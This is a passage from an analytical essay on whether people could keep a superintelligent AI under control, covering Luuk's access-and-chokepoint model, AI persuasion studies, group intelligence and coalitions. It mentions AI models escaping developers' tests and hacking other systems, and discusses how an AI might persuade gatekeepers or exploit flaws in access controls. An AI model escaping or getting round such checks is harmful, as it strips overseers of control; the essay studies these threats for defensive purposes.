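The chess figures contradict the claim that humans are all alike, but the income figures are harder to interpret because they come from societies whose laws stop clever people from simply taking what they want. The income figures may show that intelligence is a modest advantage, or that institutions are good at constraining people with an IQ of 130.

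Some tasks also leave little room for more intelligence. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, and AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. Contests, such as keeping a superintelligence confined, are different because a party only has to be better than its opponent, and Grace guesses that machines could improve on humans a lot. She adds that a superintelligence would face humans with the best tools available, including AI systems without goals of their own, so the gap would be smaller than a comparison with unaided humans suggests.

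Adam Elkus makes a related argument about reliance on other people in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). An AI without a body depends on accomplices, and accomplices lie, misunderstand and look after themselves. When Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine, informants, spies and senior officers gave him the reports he wanted to hear. People also cheat machines, as Uber and Lyft drivers did when they colluded to push up prices by gaming the software that managed them. Elkus accepts that none of this decisively refutes the stories of AI takeover. Unreliable accomplices make elaborate plots less likely to work, but an overseer can't arrange for accomplices to let an AI down, or count on it happening.

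### Safety by limiting power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) base their approach to AI policy on the difference between intelligence and power. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and describe it as a tool that people can keep control of without technical breakthroughs. In their view, a highly capable system is dangerous only if it also has power, so safety depends on limiting that power. In passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reproduces, they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and people's jobs to consist increasingly of controlling AI. Narayanan compares this change with the industrial revolution, which also redefined work almost completely.

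Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains why they think there will be time. A more capable AI affects society through a long chain of causes, and the benefits and risks arrive when somebody deploys it. For example, a hospital has to buy a system, connect it to its records and let it prescribe, and the hospital can stop at any of these steps. They think adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind what the technology can do.

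The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. AI can also cause harm before it is adopted. The models that escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 hacked into other systems while the companies were testing them, without any hospital or bank having to adopt them first. Limiting power can still work in such cases, but the developer has to impose the limits on itself before the tests begin.

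### Luuk's three pathways

Hendrik Luuk, a scientist at the drug company Pfizer, has turned the idea into a model. Luuk writes an agent's impact on the world as

impact = I·K·C + K·C + C

where I is intelligence, K is knowledge that bears on the task and C is Luuk's "control", the set of actions open to the agent. Each is a score from 0 to 1. "Access" is a clearer name for C.

Each term describes a way of having an effect. An engineer who invents a new machine needs intelligence, knowledge and access to a workshop (I·K·C). A technician who follows the manual needs only knowledge and access (K·C). A dictator's heir can ruin a country with access alone (C), because the army obeys him even if he is neither intelligent nor knowledgeable.

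C appears in every term, so the sum can be rewritten as C × (1 + K + I·K). Halving access therefore halves impact, however intelligent the agent is. For an agent that already knows everything relevant, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 raises impact only from 2C to 3C. Both results follow from the formula Luuk chose, so they aren't strong evidence for restricting access. He picked the simplest expression in which knowledge and intelligence are useless without access, and he describes it as an accounting device, not a measured law. Another formula in which impact is also zero without access could give intelligence far more weight.

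Luuk uses the example of Archimedes to argue that knowledge matters as well as intelligence. Archimedes was probably as brilliant as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the experiments that prompted the theory. A superintelligence would also have to wait for experiments. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012. A new drug needs days or weeks of synthesis, then weeks or months of toxicity testing and years of clinical trials.

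The sum describes one moment, but the worry is that a superintelligence would use its intelligence to gain more knowledge and access. Luuk therefore adds a chain of conditions for a fast catastrophe (one that takes anywhere from minutes to a couple of weeks). A superintelligent agent must exist. It must already know enough or learn it quickly, and then quickly turn that knowledge into access to something catastrophic. Its knowledge and access together must be enough to cause a catastrophe, and it must quickly use them to cause one. Preventing any one of these conditions blocks this route. Luuk relies on slow experiments to delay the learning and on chokepoints to delay the access. A chokepoint is a step that an agent cannot complete without someone else's permission or cooperation, such as a payment that needs a second signature.

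### How much faster is the cleverer agent?

Luuk next asks how much time intelligence saves. Suppose an agent faces a pool of ideas, of which a fraction r would work, and has to test them one at a time. With probability b it spots the best idea and tests that. Otherwise it picks at random, and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of success on each test is therefore b + (1 − b)r, and the average number of tests before a success is 1 divided by that. For a more intelligent agent with skill b₁ and a less intelligent one with skill b₂, the speed-up is

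M = [b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r]

The table uses Luuk's values for a superintelligent agent (b₁ = 0.9) and a regular one (b₂ = 0.1).

| Share of ideas that work (r) | Tests per success, b = 0.9 | Tests per success, b = 0.1 | Speed-up M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| 0.001 | 1.11 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

As good ideas become rarer, lucky guesses stop helping and M rises toward its upper limit of b₁/b₂, which is 9. The speed-up grows almost entirely because the regular agent needs more tests, while the superintelligent agent needs about 1.1 throughout. Luuk sees this as a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff. Superintelligence offers little advantage on easy problems. The advantage can be large on hard problems, but the superintelligent agent still has to wait for its own tests, which may take months each.

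Luuk says the ceiling does not depend on how hard the task is, which is true in the model because b₂ stays at 0.1 whatever the problem. In practice, people are probably worse at spotting the best idea when the problem is harder. If they spotted it once in a million attempts, the ceiling would be 900,000. The formula shows that the ratio of the two skills limits the advantage, but nobody knows what that ratio would be between humans and a superintelligence.

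### Waiting for permission

Luuk tested the argument with a simulation. Each simulated world contains a hundred hypotheses that might improve the agent's position, and how much one helps can depend on which others the agent has already adopted. Some can be tested only after others have succeeded, as in a technology tree. Most of the worlds also contain hypotheses that never help. Luuk set up six scenarios and ran each 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence, for 3,000 runs in all. For each run, he measured how long the agent took to make all the gains it could find.

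An ordinary test takes 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. Two of the scenarios have ten chokepoints, placed where the most later discoveries depend on them. Getting through a chokepoint takes 20 times as long as an ordinary test in the digital domain and 5 times as long in the physical one.

| Scenario | Average time, b = 0.1 | Average time, b = 0.9 | Speed-up |
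|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, 3 useless hypotheses for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, little knowledge, no chokepoints | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, little knowledge, ten chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, little knowledge, no chokepoints | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, little knowledge, ten chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

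Chokepoints reduce the digital speed-up from a factor of 8.6 to 2.8. They add 56 units to the regular agent's time and 41 to the superintelligent agent's. The regular agent loses more time, but it was already spending 90 units, mostly on bad ideas, so its total rises by a factor of only 1.6. The superintelligent agent had wasted almost no time, so its total rises by a factor of 4.9. Similarly, if one architect draws up plans in a week and another takes nine, a planning office that takes ten weeks to approve any plan reduces the first architect's advantage from a factor of nine to less than two.

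Some of the effect comes from how Luuk's agents behave. They rank hypotheses by gain per unit of cost, so the superintelligent agent leaves the chokepoints until last, and it does nothing else while it waits. The architect could apply for permission early and draw another house in the meantime, and a real superintelligence would presumably plan its work in a similar way.

The chokepoints in the simulation also let through every agent that waits, and the superintelligent agent still finishes in about a third of the regular agent's time. The delay gives people time to notice what the superintelligent agent is doing and respond, but a real official can refuse, which is a much stronger constraint.

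Luuk concludes that governments should restrict access and knowledge before considering limits on intelligence, whereas OpenAI's proposal emphasizes limits on how smart AI may become. The simulation doesn't really support Luuk's order of priorities. In the digital scenario, adding chokepoints raises the superintelligent agent's time from 10.5 to 51.5, but replacing it with a regular agent raises the time to 90.3. The difference is larger in the physical domain, where the time is 1,846 with chokepoints and 8,753 with a regular agent.

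Luuk admits that lowering intelligence delays progress in every scenario, but defends his conclusion with other arguments. He argues that if takeoff is fast, no operator could reduce a running system's intelligence as quickly as the system improved it. If takeoff is slow, restrictions on access also have time to work. Less intelligent systems are also less useful, and another developer may build the more intelligent one anyway. The point about competitors is serious. But OpenAI proposes to agree on limits in advance, so its proposal doesn't require anyone to reduce a running system's intelligence.

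### What the model leaves out

In Luuk's simulation, intelligence only affects which hypothesis an agent tests next from a list that someone else has already written. A superintelligent agent and one that guesses at random end up with roughly the same gains and differ only in how long they take. The simulation therefore leaves out the usual fear about superintelligence, which is that it would think of something nobody had listed.

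Luuk argues that further sophistication would add little, because an agent with perfect choice (b = 1) is only 2% to 12% faster than one with b = 0.9. But this compares two agents working from the same list, so it doesn't measure how useful a longer or better list would be. The model doesn't include anything like a physicist noticing that two hypotheses are the same, or finding a theory that settles fifty of them at once.

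The model also keeps test times fixed, which Luuk calls its strongest structural assumption. A superintelligence might invent an instrument that made each later experiment much faster. Luuk replies that it would first have to build and check the instrument at the old speed, but he accepts that the simulation leaves out the time saved afterwards. For example, if an instrument took a year to build and cut each experiment from a month to a day, it would save as much time as it took to build after about a dozen experiments.

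The physical bottleneck is weaker still in digital domains, as Luuk acknowledges. Software can run thousands of tests in the time a chemist needs for one. Without chokepoints, the superintelligent agent finishes the digital scenario in about a hundredth of the time it needs in the physical one. Hacking, moving money and reconfiguring a cloud server are all digital tasks, and an agent that gets the right password can do damage before anyone reacts.

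Luuk's remedy is to "put physics in the loop". An operator could require a physical key or approval by several people for the most important digital actions, though this would slow down honest users. Companies sell agents on their speed, so they have a commercial reason to remove checks that slow them down.

A gate also works only if the agent can't get around it. Luuk considers the claim that every complex system has a flaw that gives access to its most important functions, and that a superintelligence would find it. If so, he writes, restricting access is ultimately futile and people would have to depend on the superintelligence's motives. He replies that the claim doesn't follow from superintelligence alone, because the agent must also get enough information and access to exploit the flaw before the defenders respond. Engineers would have to assess whether it can do this separately for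 each system, such as a bank's payment software or a power station.

### Persuading the people who hold the keys

Even a gate without technical flaws has a person in charge of it who can be persuaded. Grace describes a world in which AI systems hold no property and cannot vote, but are so persuasive that people are constantly at risk of handing them power. Elkus's point about unreliable humans offers some hope, as does Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at persuading others to act against their own interests.

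The best evidence on persuasion since then comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. Each then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, without being told which, and gave a new rating. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

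AI moved people's opinions 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public did, 5.6 more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 more than professional canvassers. The strongest opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than the AI did. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They improved by one point, too little to distinguish from chance.

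In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

These results cast doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but do not refute it. The debaters worked alone and could not paste in prepared text, and giving up a few pence for children is a small sacrifice. An official who lets an AI into a power grid would be risking their career, and probably knows more about power grids than the participants knew about policy. However, the AI's lead was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

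The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of such claims predicted persuasion well across humans and machines. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart.

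So the AI's advantage over experts in these conversations depended on how much it could write, and an overseer can restrict that. A gatekeeper who accepts one short message every two minutes would face something about as persuasive as a coached debating champion, which is still a lot for one person to resist alone. The tested systems were not superintelligent, and a superintelligence might be much more persuasive in fifty words.

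Luuk's answer to persuasion is to require approval from more than one person. If three people must approve an action separately, the AI has to persuade all three. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. If officials were as easy to persuade and each decided independently, the AI would persuade all three about 11% of the time, and a human would do so between 1% and 4% of the time. Requiring three approvals therefore makes a bad decision much less likely, but it increases the AI's relative advantage over a human persuader. The officials also may not decide independently if the same argument works on all of them.

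Persuasion also wears off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But this fading comes too late if an official has already handed over a password or given an approval that took effect immediately. A compulsory delay between approval and action would give the official a chance to change his mind. The experiments don't show how long the delay should be, because the researchers took no measurements between the end of the conversation and the follow-up.

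## Many minds against one: when a group outthinks an individual

The debaters who lost to the AI in the persuasion experiments each worked alone. People who face someone cleverer usually look for help, and a group can often solve a problem that defeats most of its members. The problem-solving ability of a group, taken as one agent, is its collective intelligence. It rises steeply with the number of members for some tasks and hardly at all for others, so whether eight billion people could outthink a machine only somewhat cleverer than each of them depends on the task.

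AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists several advantages of groups. They divide labour, so a hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors. They pool knowledge, because teaching someone a method usually takes less effort than having them work it out alone. Members also catch one another's mistakes, and when their estimates are combined, the errors partly cancel out.

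### Averages and majorities

The cancelling of errors is the easiest gain to calculate. Suppose a hundred people guess the weight of a sack, and each is typically wrong by 10 kilograms. If their errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the average of their guesses is typically wrong by only 1 kilogram. But perhaps the sack is full of feathers, and its size misleads everyone in the same direction. If s is the typical error of one guess, n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, then

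typical error of the average = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation of just 0.1, the average of a hundred guesses is typically wrong by 3.3 kilograms, and increasing the number of guesses to a million only reduces that error to 3.2 kilograms.

Voting behaves in a similar way. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority is right when voters choose between two options. If there is an odd number n of voters, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, then

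P(majority is right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. For example, take three voters who are each right 55% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.55³, or about 17%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 41%. The majority is therefore right about 57% of the time, which is slightly better than one voter.

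The table gives the result for larger groups. In its last column, each voter ignores his own judgement one time in five and copies the same newspaper as the others. The newspaper is also right 55% of the time, so each voter alone is as reliable as before.

| Number of voters | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 45% of the time | Each right 55% of the time, but copying the same newspaper one time in five |
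|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% | 61% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 60% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 55% |

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, adding members makes a group's majority more likely to be right if each member is right more than half the time, but less likely if each is right less than half the time, as on a question that misleads most people. The majority in a group of 101 is right 84% of the time if each member is right 55% of the time, but only 16% of the time if each is right 45% of the time.

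A little copying does nearly as much damage. When the newspaper is wrong, a voter gets the right answer only if he thinks for himself (80% of the time) and does so correctly (55% of those times), or 44% of the time overall. Because that is less than half, the majority of a large crowd will almost certainly vote with the newspaper. A thousand voters therefore do no better than the newspaper, and worse than eleven voters.

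Copying is harmful here because the newspaper is no better informed than its readers. If it were right 90% of the time, the majority of 101 voters who each copied it one time in five would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 84% if none of them read it. So a crowd can gain by copying a source that is better informed than its members. When voters are independent, the best weight for each vote is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. An expert who is right 90% of the time should therefore get about eleven times the weight of someone who is right 55% of the time. Machine-learning engineers do something similar when they combine several models and give the more confident ones more weight. A commenter on the AI Impacts article says that such a combination won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films.

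But the group has to know who its experts are. When it faces a more intelligent opponent, it may be unable to identify them, because recognising the best advice on a hard question can take nearly as much skill as giving it.

### Small groups in the laboratory

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for about a century. In 1932 Marjorie Shaw gave puzzles to individuals and to groups of four, including one about getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river. On the first three puzzles, individuals found 5 correct solutions in 63 attempts, while groups found 8 in 15.

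Some of that advantage doesn't require any cooperation. If each person has an 8% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one of four people working separately solves it is 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%. Shaw's groups succeeded 53% of the time, which suggests that talking helped too, although only five groups took part. There is also direct evidence that members corrected one another. AI Impacts notes that on the last two problems, which nobody solved, most of the suggestions groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it.

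Donald Taylor and William Faust tested in 1952 whether larger groups perform better. They had students play twenty questions alone, in pairs or in fours, trying to identify an object by asking yes-or-no questions. Groups did better than individuals. Groups of four failed less often than pairs, but needed about as many questions and as much time. Counting every member's time, individuals used the least per puzzle, so four people would have solved more puzzles by working separately.

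Results for other tasks differ. AI Impacts describes a 1924 experiment in which people estimated the weights of objects, and the averages of larger groups were more accurate than those of smaller ones. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. A 2015 study of deception detection by McHaney and colleagues is the most relevant to overseers. It found that groups whose members had worked together before did better than groups of strangers, which earlier research had found did no better than individuals.

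In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues studied 699 people working in groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, bargained over limited resources and played draughts against a computer. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and in the first of two studies a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores. Psychologists find a similar general factor in individuals' intelligence test scores. The group factor was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence of the members. It was more closely related to how well they read one another's feelings and whether they shared the talking.

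Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed this in 2017 with three studies in which the members' own IQs explained about 80% of the differences in intelligence between groups. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups. They found the general factor again, and concluded that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Woolley was defending her own result, but the pooled sample is far larger than the one her critics used.

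The dispute matters when deciding whether to recruit overseers for intelligence or for listening skills. It matters less for judging whether a team could constrain a superintelligence, because these experiments compared small groups with one another, and a group can outperform most other groups without being much more capable than its best member.

### The World plays chess

Chess gives a better idea of how far a group can get. Several of the world's strongest players have each played a game against a crowd known as the World, which votes on each move. The crowd plays the move with the most votes, even if it lacks a majority.

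| Opponent | Size of the World | Official advisers | Computer analysis | Time for each of the World's moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov, 1999 | over 50,000 | 4, plus a commentator | allowed | 12 hours for the advisers, then 18 to vote | Kasparov won in 62 moves |
| Viswanathan Anand, 2024 | 68,969 | 4 | banned | about a day | Anand won in 24 moves |
| Magnus Carlsen, 2025 | over 143,000 | 5 | banned | 24 hours | Draw in 32 moves |
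| Levy Rozman, 2025 | 225,054 | 2 | banned | 24 hours | Rozman won in 41 moves |

The largest crowd lost the fourth game to Rozman, a popular chess YouTuber who is much weaker than Carlsen. Rozman is an international master, one rank below grandmaster. His win breaks the pattern of the first three games, in which the World did better as it grew.

The crowds are also smaller than they look, because anyone who votes once counts as a player. The Carlsen game received 508,000 votes, about 16,000 a move, according to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess*. The Rozman game received 988,000, about 24,000 a move. Around 100,000 people had voted on its first move, according to TarjeiJS in *GothamChess vs. The World Smashes World Record As Game Begins*, so most of them must have lost interest.

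The 1999 game was the hardest fought. Three years earlier Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters, and Microsoft, which hosted Kasparov's game, wanted to avoid another rout. It recruited four strong players aged 14 to 19 to recommend moves. One of them, the 15-year-old American champion Irina Krush, kept a tree of all the variations people had analysed on the public forum and updated it as others found improvements or refutations. This saved people from repeating one another's work and gave voters a detailed argument for each move she recommended. Much stronger players, including a school of Russian grandmasters, began to send her their ideas. From the 10th move to the 50th, the voters chose her recommendation every time.

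Many of the voters used chess programs too, but the programs of 1999 stopped being much use in the complicated endgame. Two grandmasters helped Kasparov. He also read the World's forum, and said afterwards that he had spent more time analysing this game than any other.

Crowther (2025), in *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*, argues that a few young players with engines made the game competitive, and that the voting system showed its weakness when voters didn't follow these players' best advice at a key moment. He may mean move 58, when Krush's recommendation reached the organisers late and the voters chose a weaker move. But later computer analysis shows that her move would also have lost. The World had already made its losing mistake on move 54, when the voters did follow her. The other three advisers had all recommended moves that would have held the draw, two of them choosing the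 same one.

The voters' trust in Krush had served them well for forty moves, but on move 54 it made their votes depend on a single source, like the shared newspaper. Three advisers disagreed with her, and the voters still trusted her.

An internet vote can also fail because someone stuffs the ballot. This happened on move 59, and Microsoft had to throw out all the votes.

### Why Carlsen only drew

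Anand's opponents also had advisers, but lost quickly. Pinhata's *Chess.com Community And Viswanathan Anand Breaks Record In The Largest Chess Game* describes the four coaches' job as providing analysis and commentary. Green, in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game*, thinks Anand had learned from Kasparov's difficulties. For Carlsen's game the following year, Chess.com promised in *Announcing Your Coaches For Magnus Carlsen Vs. The World* that the coaches would give regular guidance, in a style closer to that of 1999.

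The World nearly lost to Carlsen on the fifth move anyway. About 35% of the voters wanted to attack his knight with a bishop, which would have let him win a piece. *Magnus Vs. The World Update* (2025) recounts that the bishop move was ahead until a large effort on the forum turned the vote, and that it lost by only 700 votes. Carlsen thought he was slightly better after the opening, but said the World then didn't give him a single chance.

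Chess.com's *Fair Play Policy* (2024) bans engines, the software that analyses positions, but allows players in vote games to consult databases of opening moves. But nobody could watch 143,000 people at home, and a few cheats who argued well on the forum could have influenced many votes, though there is no evidence that this happened.

Carlsen also had some disadvantages. The game started from a shuffled arrangement of pieces, so his knowledge of ordinary openings was of little use, and he was busy winning two tournaments during the first weeks. Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* mentions an earlier draw with a crowd in 2002, when he was 11, and a win over Norwegian voters in 2014.

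Craig Clawitter, a national master who played for the World against Carlsen, told Connecticut Public (2025) that the World might start beating its opponents "pretty soon". But it lost to Rozman that November. In February 2026 it began a game against Judit Polgár, the strongest woman in chess history. She had a clear advantage after seven moves and checkmated the World in 27 (TarjeiJS, *Judit Polgar Crushes The World, Checkmates 77,000 Players In 27 Moves*).

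One explanation is a change in the rules. Players in the Carlsen game could see how others had voted before voting themselves. Chess.com has since hidden the votes from each player until they have made a choice, and says in *Julien Song Takes On The World Starting May 4* that this has brought the World's strength closer to that of its average player.

Hiding the votes makes them more independent, but in Condorcet's theorem independence helps only if most voters tend to be right. In a difficult position, the average player is more likely to pick a tempting mistake than the best move, so the mistake will win a vote among thousands of independent players. Visible votes and a busy forum let weaker players copy stronger ones, which makes their votes less independent but more accurate, as with the newspaper that is right 90% of the time.

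The Rozman game illustrates this. The crowd nearly pushed a pawn on move 16 that should have stayed where it was, then pushed it on move 17. In *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*, TarjeiJS quotes Dane Mattson, one of the two coaches, as saying that the discussion could not talk the voters out of their "capturing fever". The coaches won the next vote by 17 votes, and their creative move put the crowd back in the game. Three moves later, the crowd walked into a trap.

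Chess.com hasn't published measurements of the rule's effect, and the opponents and coaches changed along with the rule. One game against each opponent is very little evidence. Still, all these games fit the view that the World plays well when a few strong players do most of the thinking and can get everyone else to follow them. The rest of the crowd contributes some ideas and a lot of checking, but its votes can hurt as well as help.

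Giving the crowd AI assistance does not always help either. In November 2024 over 106,000 people played a live game against the grandmaster Hans Niemann. They chose each move from three suggestions, according to World Chess' *Historic Chess Record at Web Summit 2024* (2024). The organisers' page *Hans Niemann vs You* (2024) says that AI assisted the crowd, but Niemann still won.

### Extra pieces instead of extra people

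A weaker player can also ask for a better starting position. In January 2016 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played four games against Komodo, then one of the strongest chess engines, with a different handicap in each. Komodo started two of the games without a pawn, and in another it started without a rook and Nakamura without a knight. All three were draws. Komodo won the fourth game, in which Nakamura got four free moves at the start instead of extra material.

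The gap between them was perhaps 500 Elo points, though the ratings of engines and people aren't strictly comparable. From an equal start, a player 500 points weaker would expect about 0.05 points a game, equivalent to one draw and nine losses in ten games. Nakamura drew all three games in which he started with an extra pawn or a rook for a knight. That's too few to prove much, but a modest material advantage seems able to make up for a large gap in skill.

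The handicap needed for a fair game has grown since then. Versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero trained to play without one of their knights, a piece worth about three pawns, have beaten grandmasters in fast games. If the stronger party keeps improving, a handicap that makes the game fair this year may be too small a few years later, and the weaker party may not find out until it loses.

Nakamura kept his extra pawn whether or not he understood what Komodo was doing, whereas the World had to recognise good advice on every move to benefit from it. This is a reason to expect that people who want to constrain a superintelligence will get more from a good starting position than from a large committee.

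### Companies as superintelligences

A company that makes airliners can do things no individual could do in a lifetime. Some people conclude that such companies are already superintelligences, and that we control them with contracts, taxes and courts. AI Impacts suggests more cautiously that the history of institutions might show how people have tried to control something that regularly outperforms them.

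Yudkowsky rejects the comparison between companies and superintelligences. A comment under the article sets out the argument, which depends on a strict test. When a strong chess program makes a move that looks odd, you should assume you have missed something, because you will not find a better move yourself. The comment calls the program "instrumentally efficient" relative to you. A superintelligence would be instrumentally efficient relative to every human, in every area of life.

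Companies regularly fail this test. When a company fires its chief executive, its share price often rises at once, because investors had known for years that the appointment was a mistake. They could not profit from correcting the mistake, so it persisted. The comment adds that nobody can be confident of getting the best nuclear plant a human could imagine by paying a company or setting up a market.

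A reply to the comment accepts that companies are far less dangerous than a superintelligence could be, but argues that efficiency is relative. A company can be inefficient compared with a market, which draws on many more people, and still be efficient compared with someone who has to deal with it. History may therefore contain useful cases of people who tried in advance to constrain an institution they knew would come to outclass them.

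The reply is right that superiority comes in degrees. According to the comment itself, the chess programs of its time were far better than any human player but still sometimes made moves a human could improve on. So a system can beat everybody and still make mistakes outsiders can see, which means that seeing a company's mistakes doesn't tell us whether we could control it.

A better reason to doubt that companies are a precedent is that an airline is controlled by a state, with thousands of inspectors, lawyers and accountants whose combined ability may well exceed the airline's. An individual passenger has very little control over it. When a regulator succeeds, one large group has usually constrained another, so it is hard to say which was less intelligent. The same is true when one state restrains another.

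A company is also made up of people who can each refuse an order or show a document to a journalist, and whom the law can imprison individually. Any employee in a company of ten thousand could become a whistleblower, while a machine with the same ability might contain no potential whistleblowers. AI Impacts points out that fences and other physical measures contain humans much better than they contain digital intelligences, and that nobody can take a human mind apart and recombine its modules.

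### Work that does not divide

A group's advantage depends mostly on how much of its work the members can do separately. Suppose they can share out a fraction f of a job equally among n people, while one person has to do the rest alone. Then the group finishes faster than one person by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If a hundred people can share 90% of the job, they finish about nine times as fast as one person, and no number of people could finish more than ten times as fast. This calculation leaves out the time they spend talking to one another. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred people form 4,950, so a group that needs everyone to understand everyone else soon spends most of its time communicating as it grows.

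People can divide the marking of exam papers almost perfectly, but not the work of inventing a theory or planning a long attack, where the difficulty lies in holding many things in one mind and seeing how they fit. This may be why Thorndike's groups had no advantage at making crosswords, where every word has to fit the ones that cross it, but did well at solving them, where one member can fill in a word that another has missed. The World has the same trouble in chess, because one majority can begin an attack and a different majority can abandon it the next day.

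Groups are also slow. The crowd needed a day to choose each move, and most of the advice, argument and correction that made it strong happened during that day. A group facing an opponent that acts in seconds would have to agree on its response beforehand or leave the decision to one person.

Many people can share some of the work of overseeing an AI. A thousand engineers can each check one part of a program for faults. But if each part is harmless on its own and the danger comes from how the parts interact, all thousand may honestly report that they found nothing wrong. A very long mathematical proof would raise the same difficulty. If it had ten million lines, 100,000 readers could check a hundred lines each and confirm that every line followed from earlier ones, and there might still be nobody who could explain why the theorem is true.

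## How institutions and coalitions hold a capable individual

When the World played Carlsen at chess, its main difficulty was finding good moves. People who want to stop a tyrant usually know what they want to do, but anyone who does it alone goes to prison, so each of them has to be confident that enough others will join in. A group can solve that problem even if none of its members is as clever as the tyrant.

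Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He concluded that people are roughly equal by nature, and he thought they were even more equal in mind than in strength. He wrote that prudence is only experience, which people gain equally when they apply themselves to the same things for the same time. He added that nearly everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, which is usually a sign that something is fairly distributed.

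Hobbes's point is about killing, which is very different from control. It also implies that a strong man who knows the weak may combine against him has a reason to strike first. Hobbes thought the most reasonable way for people to be safe from others was to master as many of them as possible, by force or trickery, until nobody left could threaten them. A coalition that looks dangerous before it is ready to act may therefore provoke an attack.

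### Keeping the best hunter modest

Some societies have held down their strongest members for generations without killing many of them. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, the anthropologist Boehm (1999) describes nomadic hunting bands in which "the weak combine forces to actively dominate the strong". *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, 1993) had argued that the members of such societies make them equal deliberately, because they disapprove of bossy leaders, and that this equality is not an accident of ecology.

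Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, a man who has killed a large animal does not announce it. He sits quietly until someone asks what he saw, then says he is no good at hunting and perhaps saw something tiny. When the others go to fetch the meat, they complain loudly about walking so far for a pile of bones. A !Kung healer explained that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief, and that someday his pride will make him kill somebody. According to the healer, the insults "cool his heart and make him gentle".

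The !Kung also have a rule that a kill belongs to the owner of the first arrow that hit the animal, even if he stayed at home that day. The owner has the prestigious and rather tense job of sharing out the meat. Because men often trade arrows, the best hunter regularly brings down animals that belong to someone else. The rule works however good he is, and nobody has to be a better hunter to enforce it.

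Bands can go beyond teasing to ostracism and even execution. The Utku, a small group in Arctic Canada, ostracised the anthropologist Jean Briggs for three months, although one of their families had adopted her as a daughter. Another Arctic people, the Netsilik, executed a shaman who had begun to dominate them. Boehm admits that the record is thin. Several hundred studies of foragers contain only a few detailed accounts of a political crisis, and the report about the shaman gives almost no details. One reason for the lack of accounts is that the control usually works early. A man who expects ridicule doesn't boast, so a visiting anthropologist sees no conflict.

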